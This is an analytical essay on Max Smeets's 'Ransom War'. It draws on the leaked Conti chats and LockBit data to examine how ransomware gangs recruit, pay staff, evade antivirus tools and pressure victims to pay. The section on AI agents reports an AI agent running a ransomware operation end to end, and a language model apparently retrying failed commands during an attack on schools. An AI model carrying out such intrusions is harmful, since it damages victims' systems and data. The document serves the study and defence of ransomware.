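# Max Smeets's "Ransom War" on ransomware groups as a national security threat

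## The book, its author and the leaked Conti chats

Max Smeets's *Ransom War* (2025) examines how ransomware gangs work and how they became a threat to national security. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays a ransom. Hurst published the book in February 2025, and Oxford University Press followed in April. Smeets focuses on one gang, Conti, which appeared in 2020 and was, according to Kirkus Reviews (2025), the world's largest ransomware group for several years. His main evidence is Conti's internal chats, which a Ukrainian with access to the gang's files leaked in 2022. Later that year, a series of ransomware attacks led Costa Rica's president to declare a national emergency and speak of a "state of war".

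Smeets is a senior researcher at ETH Zurich and co-directs Virtual Routes, a research organisation that works on cyber conflict. His earlier book, *No Shortcuts*, is about why states struggle to build military cyber forces. In *Ransom War*, he argues that discussion of cyber conflict has centred on hackers who work for states or with their backing, and that the growth of ransomware groups means attention must shift to criminal groups.

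### From a lone experiment to organised crime

The first chapter is a history of ransomware. ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies published a report based on it in September 2024, *From Ransomware to Ransom War: The Evolution of a Solitary Experiment into Organized Crime*. Such histories usually start with the AIDS Trojan of 1989, a program on floppy disks handed out at a World Health Organization conference on AIDS. After the computer had been restarted 90 times, the program scrambled the names of the files and demanded $189. It did not change the files' contents, so victims could easily reverse the damage without paying, according to the security vendor Zenarmor.

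Better encryption is the first step in the sequence Smeets sets out. It let criminals scramble victims' data and charge to restore it. Botnets, networks of infected computers under one operator's remote control, then let them reach far more victims. Criminals next moved from prepaid cards to cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, which Smeets credits with anonymity and ease of use. Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* dates this change to about 2013, when Bitcoin cash machines began to appear in North American cities. The anonymity was only partial, because every Bitcoin payment is recorded in a public ledger. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) later used that ledger to trace tens of millions of dollars in likely ransoms.

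The fourth step is ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group supplies ransomware and support to other criminals, called affiliates, for a fee or a share of the ransoms. The core group builds the software, runs the servers and manages the brand. Affiliates break into the victim's network and set off the ransomware. In the typical arrangement that Gray and colleagues describe, affiliates also negotiate with the victim, while the core group controls payment processing. An affiliate therefore doesn't need to know how to write malware, and Smeets argues that this division of labour made it easier for newcomers to join.

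Gangs later adopted double extortion, in which they copy a victim's data before locking it and demand payment both to unlock the systems and to keep the data from being published. An organisation with good backups can refuse to pay for unlocking, but backups don't prevent publication. Gangs carry out the threat on leak sites, where they name their victims and publish the data of those who do not pay. Gray and colleagues date the first public leak site to 2019 and count about 80 groups that had opened one since. Hurst's description of the book includes the case of hackers who held patient data from Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania and published topless photographs of women with breast cancer when the network did not meet their demands.

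Smeets's last step is professionalisation, through which groups gained both the will and the ability to attack major organisations. The rise in ransom demands illustrates the change. Gangs that sent their malware to everyone could not know whether they had hit a pensioner's computer or a large company, so they usually asked for between $500 and $15,000, according to The Wire. A gang called SamSam was among the first to search the victim's network and set the demand according to what it found, and it took tens of thousands of dollars in a single attack. SamSam was doing this before the first leak site opened, so the steps overlap in time more than a numbered sequence implies. Smeets calls the groups at the front of this development "ransom war groups". The model remains in use. Google Cloud reports a record number of victims on leak sites in 2025, after police operations and internal quarrels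 had removed or weakened several of the biggest gangs.

Conti is Smeets's main case of a ransom war group. He examines its modus operandi (how it attacks and extorts), its organisational structure, and its branding and reputation. He includes branding and reputation because victims pay only if they expect a gang to keep its word.

### The leak of February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day Conti announced "a full support of Russian government" on its site and threatened to hit the critical infrastructure of anyone who organised a cyberattack or "any war activities" against Russia, as The Record reported in *Conti ransomware gang chats leaked by pro-Ukraine member* (2022). The announcement was strange because some of the gang's members were Ukrainian. Alex Holden, the Ukrainian-born founder of Hold Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that the gang had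 not differentiated between its members until then.

Conti soon softened the statement, saying that it did not ally with any government and that it condemned the war. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) and The Record put the change a few hours after the first statement, while Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) puts it two days later. Rival gangs were more careful. LockBit, which also had members on both sides of the border, declared that "for us it is just business and we are all apolitical".

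On 27 February, two days after the first statement, journalists and security researchers received an email with Conti's chat logs, and a new Twitter account, ContiLeaks, posted links to them. The first batch covered 29 January 2021 to the day of the leak. Over the following days, the account added chats from 2020 and access details for servers that it attributed to Conti. The Intercept (2022) also lists training documentation, hacking tools and source code among the leaked material. The leaker posted a file that supposedly contained the source code of Conti's ransomware, but would give the password only to "trusted parties".

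Sources still disagree about who leaked the chats. The Record reported on the day of the leak that a member of the gang, believed to be Ukrainian, had hacked its chat server. Rapid7 inferred from the amount of material that the leaker was probably a very senior member or a group of disgruntled affiliates. The Cipher Brief repeated the insider account in *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs* in 2025, and Cornell, Roughan and colleagues still wrote of "an apparent insider" in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* in 2026.

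In the other version, the leaker was a Ukrainian security researcher who had never belonged to the gang. Holden said so within days, in an interview for Krebs (2022), *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries, Part I*, the first of the journalist Brian Krebs's articles on the chats. The news site BleepingComputer seems to have changed its account of who the leaker was. Vumetric's *Conti ransomware's internal chats leaked after siding with Russia* (2022), a summary of the site's first report, calls the leaker "an angry member", while eDiscovery Today (2022), summarising the same article, calls the leaker a Ukrainian researcher.

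CNN then found a man with a good claim to be the leaker, whom Lyngaas calls by the pseudonym Danylo in *‘I can fight with a keyboard’*. Danylo said that in 2016 he first got into the computers of what became Conti, and that he had watched quietly for years and passed information to European police. He also said that an FBI agent had asked him to stop leaking because exposure might drive the gang to new servers. To check his story, CNN reviewed evidence that he had access to the ContiLeaks account and to a website used for sharing the data. This makes the researcher version better supported than the insider one. The early insider reports rest on inference from the timing and size of the leak, and nobody has produced a member who claims to have done it. Danylo declined to explain in detail how he got in, so that remains unknown.

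### Checks on authenticity

Several people could check the leak against Conti correspondence they already held. BleepingComputer had earlier obtained internal messages about Conti's attack on the photo company Shutterfly, and it used them to confirm that the leaked messages were valid. Vitali Kremez, head of the security firm AdvIntel, had tracked the gang for years and identified the source as a log server for the Jabber chat system that Conti ran itself. An analyst at Recorded Future who had dealt with the gang also vouched for the logs. Rapid7 saw Conti taking down exposed infrastructure by 2 March, which also suggests that the leak was authentic.

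Bitcoin payments are stronger evidence that the chats are authentic than any of these opinions. Gray and colleagues extracted 665 Bitcoin addresses from the Jabber chats and looked them up in the public ledger. Addresses in the leak had received funds from known Conti and Ryuk ransom payments. Ryuk was an earlier ransomware strain that the same people are thought to have run. A forger could have copied known addresses into a fake chat, but it would have been much harder to invent hundreds of others with a fitting payment history recorded before the leak.

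A weaker argument, which Gray and colleagues also mention, is that gaps in the logs coincide with police action against the gang. Krebs, who describes this match, rightly calls it rough. He ties one gap to an American operation that began on 22 September 2020 against Trickbot, a botnet that Conti used, yet he quotes messages that members sent on 23 September and 26 October. He ties the other to the 26 January 2021 seizure of Emotet, another malware network that Conti relied on, but that gap began in November, ten weeks before the seizure, and ended three days after it.

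### The size of the record and its gaps

Most studies of the leak use the Jabber messages. A second set comes from Rocket.Chat, a team discussion program that the people who broke into networks used for some of their conversations. *When the hackers get hacked*, which Keijzer wrote for the Dutch security firm Northwave, describes the Jabber files. Northwave translated the whole leak into English and published the translation, which Cornell and colleagues use.

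| Counted by | Chat system | Period | Messages | Aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Jabber | 21 June 2020 to 25 February 2022 | 168,624 | 463 |
| Keijzer | Jabber | 21 June 2020 to 2 March 2022 | 168,740 | 465 |
| Cornell and colleagues | Jabber | 21 June 2020 to 2 March 2022 | 168,740 | 450 |
| Gray and colleagues | Rocket.Chat | 31 August 2020 to 26 February 2022 | 88,110 | 248 |

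The difference of 116 Jabber messages may come from the last few days, which fall outside the period that Gray and colleagues give. Some messages are dated 2 March, so someone was still copying the gang's chats three days after the leak began. This fits Danylo's claim that he kept access to some of its systems.

No Jabber messages survive between 16 November 2020 and 29 January 2021. Nearly two thirds of the messages (107,967) date from the five months before that gap and the rest from the thirteen months after it, so any analysis that pools the whole record leans towards Conti as it was in 2020. Cornell and colleagues compared who wrote to whom in different fortnights and found four distinct phases. The average correlation was 0.428 between two fortnights from the same phase, but only 0.085 between two from different phases. An organisation chart drawn from all twenty months therefore merges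 several arrangements that did not exist together.

Aliases also don't correspond one to one with people. One individual could use several, and Krebs reports that everyone in the gang had to take a new nickname after the Emotet seizure, so some people may appear twice. KELA (2022), an intelligence firm, found that the chats partly overlap with a separate leak about Trickbot's operators, which makes it even less clear who belonged to the group. Researchers disagree about the roles of even the most active aliases. Keijzer describes "target" as chiefly a human resources manager, whereas Gray and colleagues describe him as managing the teams that gain access to victims. "Professor" is a senior developer and tester in Keijzer's account, but a ransom negotiator in that of Gray and colleagues.

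Some of this disagreement comes from the language. Members wrote in Russian, often in criminal slang, and Check Point Research cites a conversation about getting past email blacklists that automatic translation turned into nonsense. To deal with this, Gray and colleagues had a native speaker who knows the criminal underground among their annotators and kept a dictionary of slang. They also read the ten messages on either side of every Bitcoin address.

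Other messages are missing or unreadable. Members encrypted some of their conversations with the Off-the-Record Messaging tool, and Check Point Research notes that most of the reports middle managers demanded from their staff went through that tool or private note-sharing services. For a book about extortion, the largest gap is the gang's conversations with its victims. Keijzer found none directly in the chats, only passages that members had pasted in, because Conti talked to victims mainly through a separate portal. Members used Jabber to ask for their wages and expenses, so the record contains much more about how the gang ran itself than about how it bargained.

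## How Conti hired, paid and managed its people

Check Point Research labelled most of the active members in the Jabber chats by occupation and found eight main groups. Krebs on Security (2022) lists similar departments, most with their own budgets and leaders. An attack involved nearly all of these departments.

### The division of labour in an attack

Coders wrote the ransomware, the programs that first infected computers, and the control panels staff used. Reverse engineers took other people's software apart to see how it worked. In mid-2020, while Conti was developing its own ransomware, they studied Maze, a competing program that some of Conti's affiliates were then using. Crypters altered the code so that antivirus products would not recognise it, and testers checked it against those products. Bentley, who led this work, told a new tester that Microsoft updated its built-in antivirus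 about every four hours and that the team had to repeat its checks just as often.

Security companies did not want Conti as a customer, so the gang sometimes bought through intermediaries. A later article on Krebs on Security (2022) describes how Conti spent $60,000 on Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing a network's defences. Half the money apparently went to a legitimate company that secretly bought the licence for Conti.

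Conti got into most networks through the Trickbot and Emotet botnets, and it seems to have contracted out the sending of infected emails. On an average day it had access to tens of thousands of compromised computers. It subscribed to services that identify who is behind an internet address, and used them to find machines inside large companies. Its hackers then tried to extend their control from one machine to the whole network, so that they could copy the data and lock it. Members called these hackers pentesters, after the legitimate profession of breaking into a client's network to test it.

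Researchers then worked out how much the victim could afford. Conti often set its demand as a percentage of the victim's annual revenue. In October 2021, a member called Bloodrush asked Bentley to buy access to two business databases, Crunchbase Pro and ZoomInfo, to get details of companies' earnings, insurance and board members. The same department negotiated with victims, managed the leak site and scheduled the publication of stolen data for victims who missed the deadline.

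Conti had outside helpers too. One member said he knew a journalist who would intimidate victims for 5% of the payout. A man members called "the Spaniard", who worked for a Canadian firm that helps ransomware victims recover, was on friendly terms with the gang. In December 2021, a negotiator for one victim told Conti the most the company's board would pay, $1 million.

In a typical ransomware-as-a-service arrangement, affiliates break into networks and negotiate with victims. Conti worked with affiliates but also had its own staff for both jobs.

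### The managers

Stern ran the gang. He set its direction, paid many of the salaries and managed most of the expenses. He sometimes messaged everyone about their progress and at other times disappeared for days. Mango, one level below him, dealt with whatever came up between the coders and the people who ran infection campaigns. He also helped with hiring and paid part of the workforce.

Target managed the hackers' teams and their workload, and was also in charge of hiring, training and Conti's physical offices. This range of duties probably explains why Keijzer describes his role so differently from Gray and colleagues. In 2020 the offices housed mainly testers, hackers and negotiators, and Target mentioned two offices for the staff who spoke to victims. Another office, under Professor, opened that August for programmers and system administrators.

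Buza's role is less clear. Check Point Research describes Buza as the technical manager in charge of Conti's coders, and says someone called Veron handles relations with Emotet. Krebs on Security treats "Buza" as the gang's word for Emotet itself, with its own group of more than 50 coders. Either reading could fit many of the messages because the boundary between Conti and its suppliers was loose.

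### Recruitment and staff who did not know

Conti's recruiters relied mainly on headhunter.ru, a Russian job site. Stern forbade them to advertise developer jobs there, so they bought software that gave them unauthorized access to the site's CVs and emailed candidates directly. They also paid for ordinary employer subscriptions to several job sites. One recruiter, Salamandra, told Stern that colleagues had already opened a quarter or more of the relevant CVs on one of these sites. Recruiters were supposed to remove the candidate's name from a CV before passing it to the hiring manager, but they sometimes forgot. They then relayed questions between the two so that neither would learn the other's identity.

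Stern also offered coders a bonus for bringing in a friend who lasted more than a month, equal to the friend's second salary. Recruiters took contact details from a criminal forum discussion in which people had applied to join a rival gang, REvil. A former security tester got a job by hacking into Conti's Jabber server and writing to Stern directly.

In May 2021, after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, several of the forums banned advertisements for ransomware. Gray and colleagues follow a user called IT_Work, who advertised on such forums from June to September for programmers, analysts and designers, as though for ordinary IT projects. A disgruntled Conti affiliate, m1Geelka, identified the adverts as Conti's. By the end of the year, a user called JordanConti was openly recruiting hackers and spammers on RAMP, a forum that a former ransomware gang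 leader had set up after the ban.

The disguised adverts brought in people who did not know they were joining a criminal group. A manager told one applicant for a coding job that the company made software for penetration testers. Zulas, who probably wrote the server side of Trickbot, even mentioned his real name. When he didn't understand a remark about how widely his program had spread, his manager told him the program was for analysing advertisements. Other staff asked why their employer paid in cryptocurrency, used only encrypted chat and had no name.

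Stern explained how Conti kept such people. A coder might work on one component without seeing the whole project. By the time he understood what the project was for, he had worked many hours without trouble, and Conti offered him a raise. Stern thought only moral objections would then make anyone leave. Krebs on Security found high turnover among junior staff in the same chats, which fits poorly with Stern's confidence, although people may have left because of the work rather than its purpose. Nobody has established how many members were unaware, or for how long.

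### Pay and discipline

Conti paid its staff in Bitcoin on the 1st and 15th of the month. According to Krebs on Security, most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week, with shifts staggered so that someone was always on duty. In July 2021 Mango complained to Stern that forum users who saw the advertised $2,000 salary had accused Conti of recruiting "galley slaves". Mango had replied to them that some coders earned $5,000 to $10,000.

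The Nightly's *Conti leaks*, which covers research at Deakin University in Australia, reports much higher pay for new employees, typically $10,000 to $20,000 a month. But a budget that Mango sent to Stern, which Gray and colleagues reproduce, supports the lower range. The averages below follow from Mango's figures.

| Mango's team | People | Monthly salaries | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
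| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Open-source intelligence | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Mango's teams were only part of Conti, and Conti's size changed quickly. He counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on the payroll twelve days later. Fraud Intelligence's *In the trenches of ransom war* (2025), on a talk by Smeets, says the gang had up to 100 members at a time. This is consistent with Mango's counts and far below the about 450 aliases in the chats, some of which belonged to outside partners and people who had left.

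Negotiators and the researchers who helped them instead earned a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom. On a $1 million ransom, that was $5,000 to $10,000, or several months' wages for a tester. They therefore had a personal stake in whether a particular victim paid, unlike the coders, whose salaries did not depend on it.

Managers fined people for poor work, most often in the coding teams, but they also took $100 from the person who deposited the gang's money because he had missed a payment. The fines funded an employee-of-the-month award worth half the winner's salary, given for work such as inventing a new way of delivering malware or sticking with a difficult problem. Check Point Research judged that fines did not motivate staff enough, and managers turned to threatening dismissal. The hackers had the hardest hours because a defender might notice an intrusion at any moment, and they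 were expected to be available even over New Year.

Conti often failed to pay its bills on time. Several times a week, someone asked for money to pay overdue invoices for servers or domain names. In September 2020 an employee called Carter told Stern that they had forgotten to renew a domain, and so had probably lost control of infected computers. A missed payment could cost the gang far more than the bill, because each of those computers was a possible way into a victim's network.

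### Income and expenses

Conti mostly kept its dealings with victims off Jabber, so Gray and colleagues found only $3.4 million in ransom payments at addresses in the leak. They looked for the rest in Bitcoin's public ledger, starting from 32 confirmed Conti ransom addresses. Seventeen of these had immediately split the money between two wallets in exact percentages. They interpreted the smaller share as the core group's and the larger as the affiliate's. One victim paid 22 bitcoin, of which 5.5 (25%) went to the core group and 16.5 (75%) to the affiliate.

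They then searched for other addresses with the same pattern. An address counted as a likely ransom payment if it met three conditions:

- It had sent money, directly or through other addresses, to an address in the leak.
- It had split its money by an exact multiple of 5%.
- More than 99% of its money had come from a low-risk exchange, such as the American company Gemini, or from one large unidentified group of addresses that had funded many known Conti ransoms.

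The last condition makes sense because a company paying a ransom usually buys Bitcoin from a reputable seller, whereas money moving between criminals often comes from elsewhere. The search found 75 addresses that had received $83.9 million. Gray and colleagues assigned $26.5 million of this to Ryuk, because the addresses that received it were in use before March 2020, and $57.4 million to Conti. Adding the payments in the leak and $17.1 million from a public database brought the total for both gangs to $104.4 million. They also found $31.2 million in expenses, almost all of it salaries and reimbursements.

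The $73.2 million difference overstates Conti's profit, because the income includes Ryuk's ransoms and counts each ransom in full, before the affiliate took his share. Conti's most common share among the confirmed payments was 20%. At that rate, it would have kept about $11.5 million of the $57.4 million. Even if it had kept all of the other $20.5 million in Conti ransoms, it would have received about $32 million, barely more than its expenses.

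This is only a rough estimate, since Conti's share ranged from 5% to 40% and the search missed many payments. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis attributed at least $180 million to Conti in 2021 alone. Fraud Intelligence also puts Conti's receipts in the hundreds of millions. Gray and colleagues may well be right that the business was highly profitable for the core group, but the payments they traced don't establish it.

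Conti's expenses are uncertain too. Gray and colleagues attribute $21.9 million to salaries, while Mango's teams would have cost about $2.9 million over the twenty months of the chats. Other teams and better-paid managers account for some of the gap. Tramp, one of the leaders, received $1.2 million at addresses he appeared to claim as his own, and Mango received $470,000. Some of the "salary" addresses may also have received money other than wages.

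### How far Conti resembled a firm

In *Inside ransomware groups*, Phipps and Nurse (2026) tested the comparison on Conti and two other large gangs, LockBit and BlackCat. They reviewed 551 sources, including news articles, official reports and the gangs' own statements, and found a business-like division of labour in all three. The evidence is strongest for Conti, partly because less had leaked about the other two. Conti may also have been unusually large. Vectra AI's *From Conti to The Gentlemen* compares Conti with a gang whose chats leaked in 2026 and concludes that the corporate structure had become smaller and less centralised.

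The three gangs paid affiliates differently. BlackCat collected the ransom and passed on up to 90%. LockBit let the affiliate collect it and send back 20%. Conti, according to Phipps and Nurse, paid affiliates a set wage. The payments that Gray and colleagues traced contradict this as a general rule, because they were split by exact percentages, which a set wage would not produce. It seems more likely that Conti paid its own hackers a salary and shared ransoms with outside partners. Some secondary sources may have called both groups affiliates.

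A firm also has specialised jobs, and Kirkus Reviews describes the ecosystem that Smeets portrays as "highly specialized if inefficient". Krebs agrees about the inefficiency. But *Conti Inc* (2023) used machine learning to sort the chats by topic and found that only 4% of individuals had specialised discussions, while the rest talked about a wide range of subjects. People with narrow jobs still discuss pay, holidays and one another's work, so the result doesn't disprove the division of labour, but it does suggest that the departments were less separate than a list of them implies.

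The comparison is weakest on enforcement. No court enforces a gang's contracts, so an employee could not challenge a fine or sue for unpaid wages, and Conti could not sue an employee who stole from it. Its managers monitored staff instead. Reshaev, a senior manager, told a subordinate to install monitoring software on every administrator's computer and check their activity each week. When a member called Bio noticed that Tramp was watching him handle a ransom payment, Tramp replied that nobody could fully trust "people from the street" around that kind of money. People who felt cheated could retaliate by exposing the group, as m1Geelka did in August 2021 by publishing Conti's internal training material and the addresses of some of its servers.

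Conti's internal rules were no more reliable than contracts. Reshaev told a member who wanted to attack a sports treatment centre that the group's policy prohibited attacks on healthcare. Conti nevertheless attacked Ireland's public health service in May 2021.

The gang also depended heavily on Stern. He went silent in mid-January 2022, and members began to report problems with their pay. A few days before the leak, a manager called Frances told staff to take two or three months off while the group reorganised, because the bosses were absent and Conti was attracting too much attention. A company that lost its chief executive would still exist legally and have a bank account and someone authorised to sign for it.

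Contacts within the gang changed a great deal over the four periods that Cornell and colleagues identified, although the comparison also suggests a stable organisation chart. They counted messages sent in the same direction less than an hour apart as one episode, so that a rapid exchange would not count as dozens of separate contacts. The last column of the table gives the correlation between fortnights in the same period, where 1 would mean that two fortnights had the same pattern of contacts.

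| Period | Messages per day | Active aliases | Average correlation within the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June to 18 September 2020 | 788.8 | 263 | 0.744 |
| 18 September to 16 November 2020 | 640.5 | 172 | 0.546 |
| 29 January to 1 December 2021 | 162.1 | 320 | 0.403 |
| 1 December 2021 to 2 March 2022 | 121.6 | 148 | 0.383 |

The third period has the most aliases, but it lasted more than three times as long as any other, so the count does not mean more people were active at once. The usual description of Conti combines these periods. For example, the details about its offices come from 2020, while Mango's counts of employees come from July 2021, in a period when members sent about a fifth as many messages a day as in the first summer. Even within 2021, contacts changed a good deal.

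The last change was partly a move to another chat server. On 22 October 2021 an alias called Defender began sending instructions for connecting to it. The record contains 168 copies, most of them sent within four minutes. Many members soon wrote less on the old server, though some busy ones stayed for weeks. The fall in activity does not mean Conti had lost that many people. The most active aliases were easy to find in every period, and most of the turnover was among those who wrote little, so a chart is more reliable for managers such as Stern and Mango than for the people under them.

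### AI agents and the need for staff

Conti spent much of its payroll on repetitive work, some of which AI agents can now do. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* describes the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish, and predicts that agents will very likely reshape the work of affiliates within six to twelve months. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 report for the security company Bitdefender, examines an attack on British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM gang, which Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* connects to one of Conti's core teams. The attacker revised and retried failed commands within 40 to 101 seconds, however large the revision, but took minutes to start a new task. Baciu infers that a person chose the tasks and a language model handled the retries, which would mean that the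 model did only part of a hacker's job.

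## How ransomware groups persuade victims to pay

Under double extortion, a victim pays for the gang's promises to supply a working key and delete the stolen data. The victim has to pay first and can't take the gang to court if it breaks either promise, so the best guide to what the gang will do is how it treated earlier victims. The gang, which lives by deceit and theft, must convince the people it has just robbed that it will keep its word. Smeets calls this the trust paradox. In *The Ransomware Trust Paradox*, a 2024 conference talk, he argues that gangs cannot make money without this trust, and he discussed it as one of the book's findings in Lawfare's *‘Ransom War’ with Max Smeets* (2025).

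A gang has a financial reason to be honest, because a reputation for cheating could deprive it of later ransoms, while it loses almost nothing by handing over a key. Victims learn of a gang's reputation partly through the professional negotiators they hire. A commentator on WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, points out that a negotiator who has heard that a gang withholds keys or holds on to data may advise the client not to pay.

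This reasoning works better for decryption keys than for promises to delete stolen data. A victim can ask the gang to unlock a few files before paying, and learns soon after paying whether the key works on the rest, but has no way to confirm that the gang has deleted every copy of a file. A victim who paid for secrecy also has good reason not to complain publicly if the gang demands more money, so the gang's reputation may not suffer. *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports experts' view that hackers have no incentive to walk away from a victim. That seems too strong for a gang that hopes to sell keys under the same name for years, but it may be close to the truth for one that only charges victims to keep their data secret.

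### Publicity and the press

A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to its victim, whereas state hackers usually try to stay hidden because a victim who discovers them will shut them out. Smeets argues that the gang also wants future victims to hear that it delivers what it promises. Sophos describes gangs that write FAQs for journalists, give long interviews and recruit writers. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, a study of LockBit's business by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, reports that LockBit's administrator paid people $1,000 to have the gang's logo tattooed on them. Analyst1's *LockBit Takedown & Operation Cronos* argues that a core group also needs a solid reputation to attract affiliates, and that it builds one mainly through media coverage and visibility on the dark web.

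Journalists and security companies can strengthen a gang's brand without meaning to. An article that ranks a gang as the world's most dangerous, or mentions that its decryption keys work, also advertises the gang. Smeets calls for a code of ethics on reporting for the media and companies that publish threat intelligence. He also wants governments to adopt policies that undermine victims' trust in gangs.

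Such a code would face a difficulty because a victim deciding whether to pay needs to know if the gang's keys work, and truthfully confirming that they do helps the gang. It would be easier to agree on how to report what gangs say about themselves. For example, IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) states that criminals wrote every listing it counts, that none of the seven Dutch organisations named had publicly confirmed a break-in, and that a listing is partly a negotiating tactic.

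### Conti's broken promises

Conti doesn't fit the argument very well. In 2021 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the more successful gangs usually work hard to look reliable, but that Conti had shown no sign of caring about its reputation with future victims. One of Unit 42's clients paid and recovered only a small fraction of the promised files before Conti's representatives disappeared. Another needed a list of the files Conti had accessed so it could notify the people affected. Conti agreed to provide one in return for payment, then said it had already deleted the data. When Ireland's health service refused to pay, Conti provided what it said was a free decryption key but still threatened to publish the stolen data.

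Conti still routinely took multi-million-dollar payments, as Krebs on Security wrote in March 2022. The two clients Conti cheated may have been exceptions, since the FBI had already connected the gang to more than 400 attacks and Unit 42 doesn't estimate how often this happened.

Victims may also have paid despite their doubts. Leaving the stolen data aside, paying makes financial sense if the amount a working key would save, multiplied by the victim's estimate of the chance of getting one, is greater than the ransom. If the ransom is $1 million, a hospital that would save $10 million with a working key needs only a chance above 10%. A company with good backups, which would save $1.2 million, needs a chance above 83%. A bad reputation is therefore most likely to deter victims who could recover on their own. Conti attacked hospitals, emergency dispatchers and police forces, many of which could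 not withstand a long outage. Its record suggests that a gang can survive some broken promises if its victims are desperate enough.

### LockBit's affiliates and their negotiations

Smeets later studied LockBit, using data that Britain's National Crime Agency had seized from the gang in February 2024. The agency gave him supervised access to data on LockBit 3.0, the version in use from 2022. He also examined leaked data from LockBit 4.0, which the gang launched after the seizure. He presented the results in December 2025 at Black Hat Europe, a security conference in London.

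LockBit 3.0 had 194 affiliates. According to WeLiveSecurity's account of the talk, 110 of them (57%) negotiated with a victim, and 80 of those (73%) received a ransom. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, from May 2024, lists 119 affiliates who negotiated, which would make the rates 61% and 67%. The agency's figure is probably right, because the agency also counted 75 affiliates who never negotiated, and the two numbers add up to 194. Either way, 114 affiliates apparently earned nothing from LockBit.

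These rates don't mean that most victims paid, because an affiliate who failed with dozens of victims and succeeded with one would still be among the 80. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware, reputation, risk* reports that only 8% of victims paid across two versions of LockBit, according to one of Smeets's slides.

Most negotiations followed a script. The ransom note contained a link to a chat page, where the affiliate named a price, offered to unlock two files for free and threatened to publish the data if the victim didn't pay. Affiliates couldn't unlock anything themselves. Gray and colleagues found that LockBit 4.0 affiliates passed the test files to the administrator, who often took several hours to return them. The administrator joined the chat and handed over the decryption program only after the affiliate had collected the ransom and passed on LockBit's 20%, so the victim had to trust both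 of them.

Smeets found that affiliates set their prices crudely. They had so many victims that they didn't search the stolen data for compromising material that might justify a higher demand, and they preferred a new victim to a long negotiation. If a victim hadn't paid after a few weeks, an affiliate might assume that the attack had done little damage and accept less money for not publishing the data. Some affiliates were probably more careful. Forescout reviewed 20 LockBit attacks on critical infrastructure by ten affiliates and found wide differences in skill and tactics.

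Many victims bargained badly. Some told the affiliate at the start that they had no backups and were desperate to get their data back. Others said they couldn't afford the ransom or that they served the local community, but won no sympathy. A few sent the gang copies of their insurance documents to show how much they could pay. WeLiveSecurity's commentator thinks the insurance schedule may be the most valuable document a criminal can find, and advises companies to keep it off their main network. Smeets believes that small and medium-sized companies in particular could learn to avoid such mistakes. *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks* (Voce and Morgan, 2026), an Australian government study, offers some support for this, concluding that victims can make rational decisions even under great stress and that help with assessing the risks must be readily available when an attack happens.

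### Whether paying keeps a company out of the news

Gangs tell victims that they can avoid bad publicity by paying. Smeets compared press reports on 100 companies that had paid a ransom with reports on 100 that had refused. He told Computer Weekly that journalists were more likely to write about the companies that had paid. In his talk, he said that paying did not appear to reduce public exposure and that "if anything, it increases it" (Black Hat, 2025).

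The comparison does not show that paying causes coverage, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. A large company whose factories have stopped is under more pressure to pay than a small one with good backups, and journalists would be more interested in it whether or not it paid. Coverage could also come first and push a company into paying. Computer Weekly reports the direction of the difference but not its size, so it is hard to tell how much of it could be due to chance. A better test would match companies by size, industry and length of outage, and count only stories published after each company decided whether to pay. Smeets regards the findings as initial and hopes to test them with further research.

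Even so, the result is evidence against what gangs promise. Gangs name companies that refuse to pay on their leak sites, so one would expect those companies to get more coverage than companies that pay. Smeets's explanation, according to WeLiveSecurity, is that the payment becomes the story and suggests that the company has lost control. Journalists must first find out about the payment, and sometimes they learn of it from the gang's own records. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes the leaked chats of a gang that has largely stopped locking systems and makes its money from stealing data. The chats identified several victims who had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

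### Whether paying can be cheaper

WeLiveSecurity's commentator objects that publicity is only one harm from an attack and that paying can be cheaper. A working key may get a company running again in hours rather than days. Without it, the company may have to buy new hardware, restore its backups and check that they are clean. Companies also have a duty to their shareholders, and their insurers want to keep the claim small. The commentator says that attacks have often cost companies that refused several times as much as companies that paid, and cites the casino operators Caesars, which paid, and MGM, which refused. The comparison has the same weakness as Smeets's press comparison, since the two companies differed in more than their decision about the ransom.

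The commentator also concedes that the decryption key may not work, that criminals may see a company that paid as worth attacking again, and that each payment supports the ransomware business. The National Crime Agency found numerous cases in which a LockBit victim had paid, the decryption program had failed and nobody from the gang had helped.

Paying is easiest to defend when a company cannot operate and has no other way to recover. The case for paying is much weaker when the gang's only leverage is stolen data. Coveware, which helps companies respond to attacks, points out that paying rarely removes the legal duty to notify regulators or customers. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80% of the data-theft cases it handled ended without a payment. Its clients have professional advice, so other victims may pay more often.

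### Operation Cronos

In February 2024, the National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from ten other countries and bodies took over LockBit's systems in Operation Cronos. At the time, LockBit was responsible for about a quarter of all ransomware attacks. Police seized 34 servers and about 1,000 decryption keys. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* explains that the agency redesigned LockBit's leak site and spent a week posting daily articles there about how the group worked before taking the site down.

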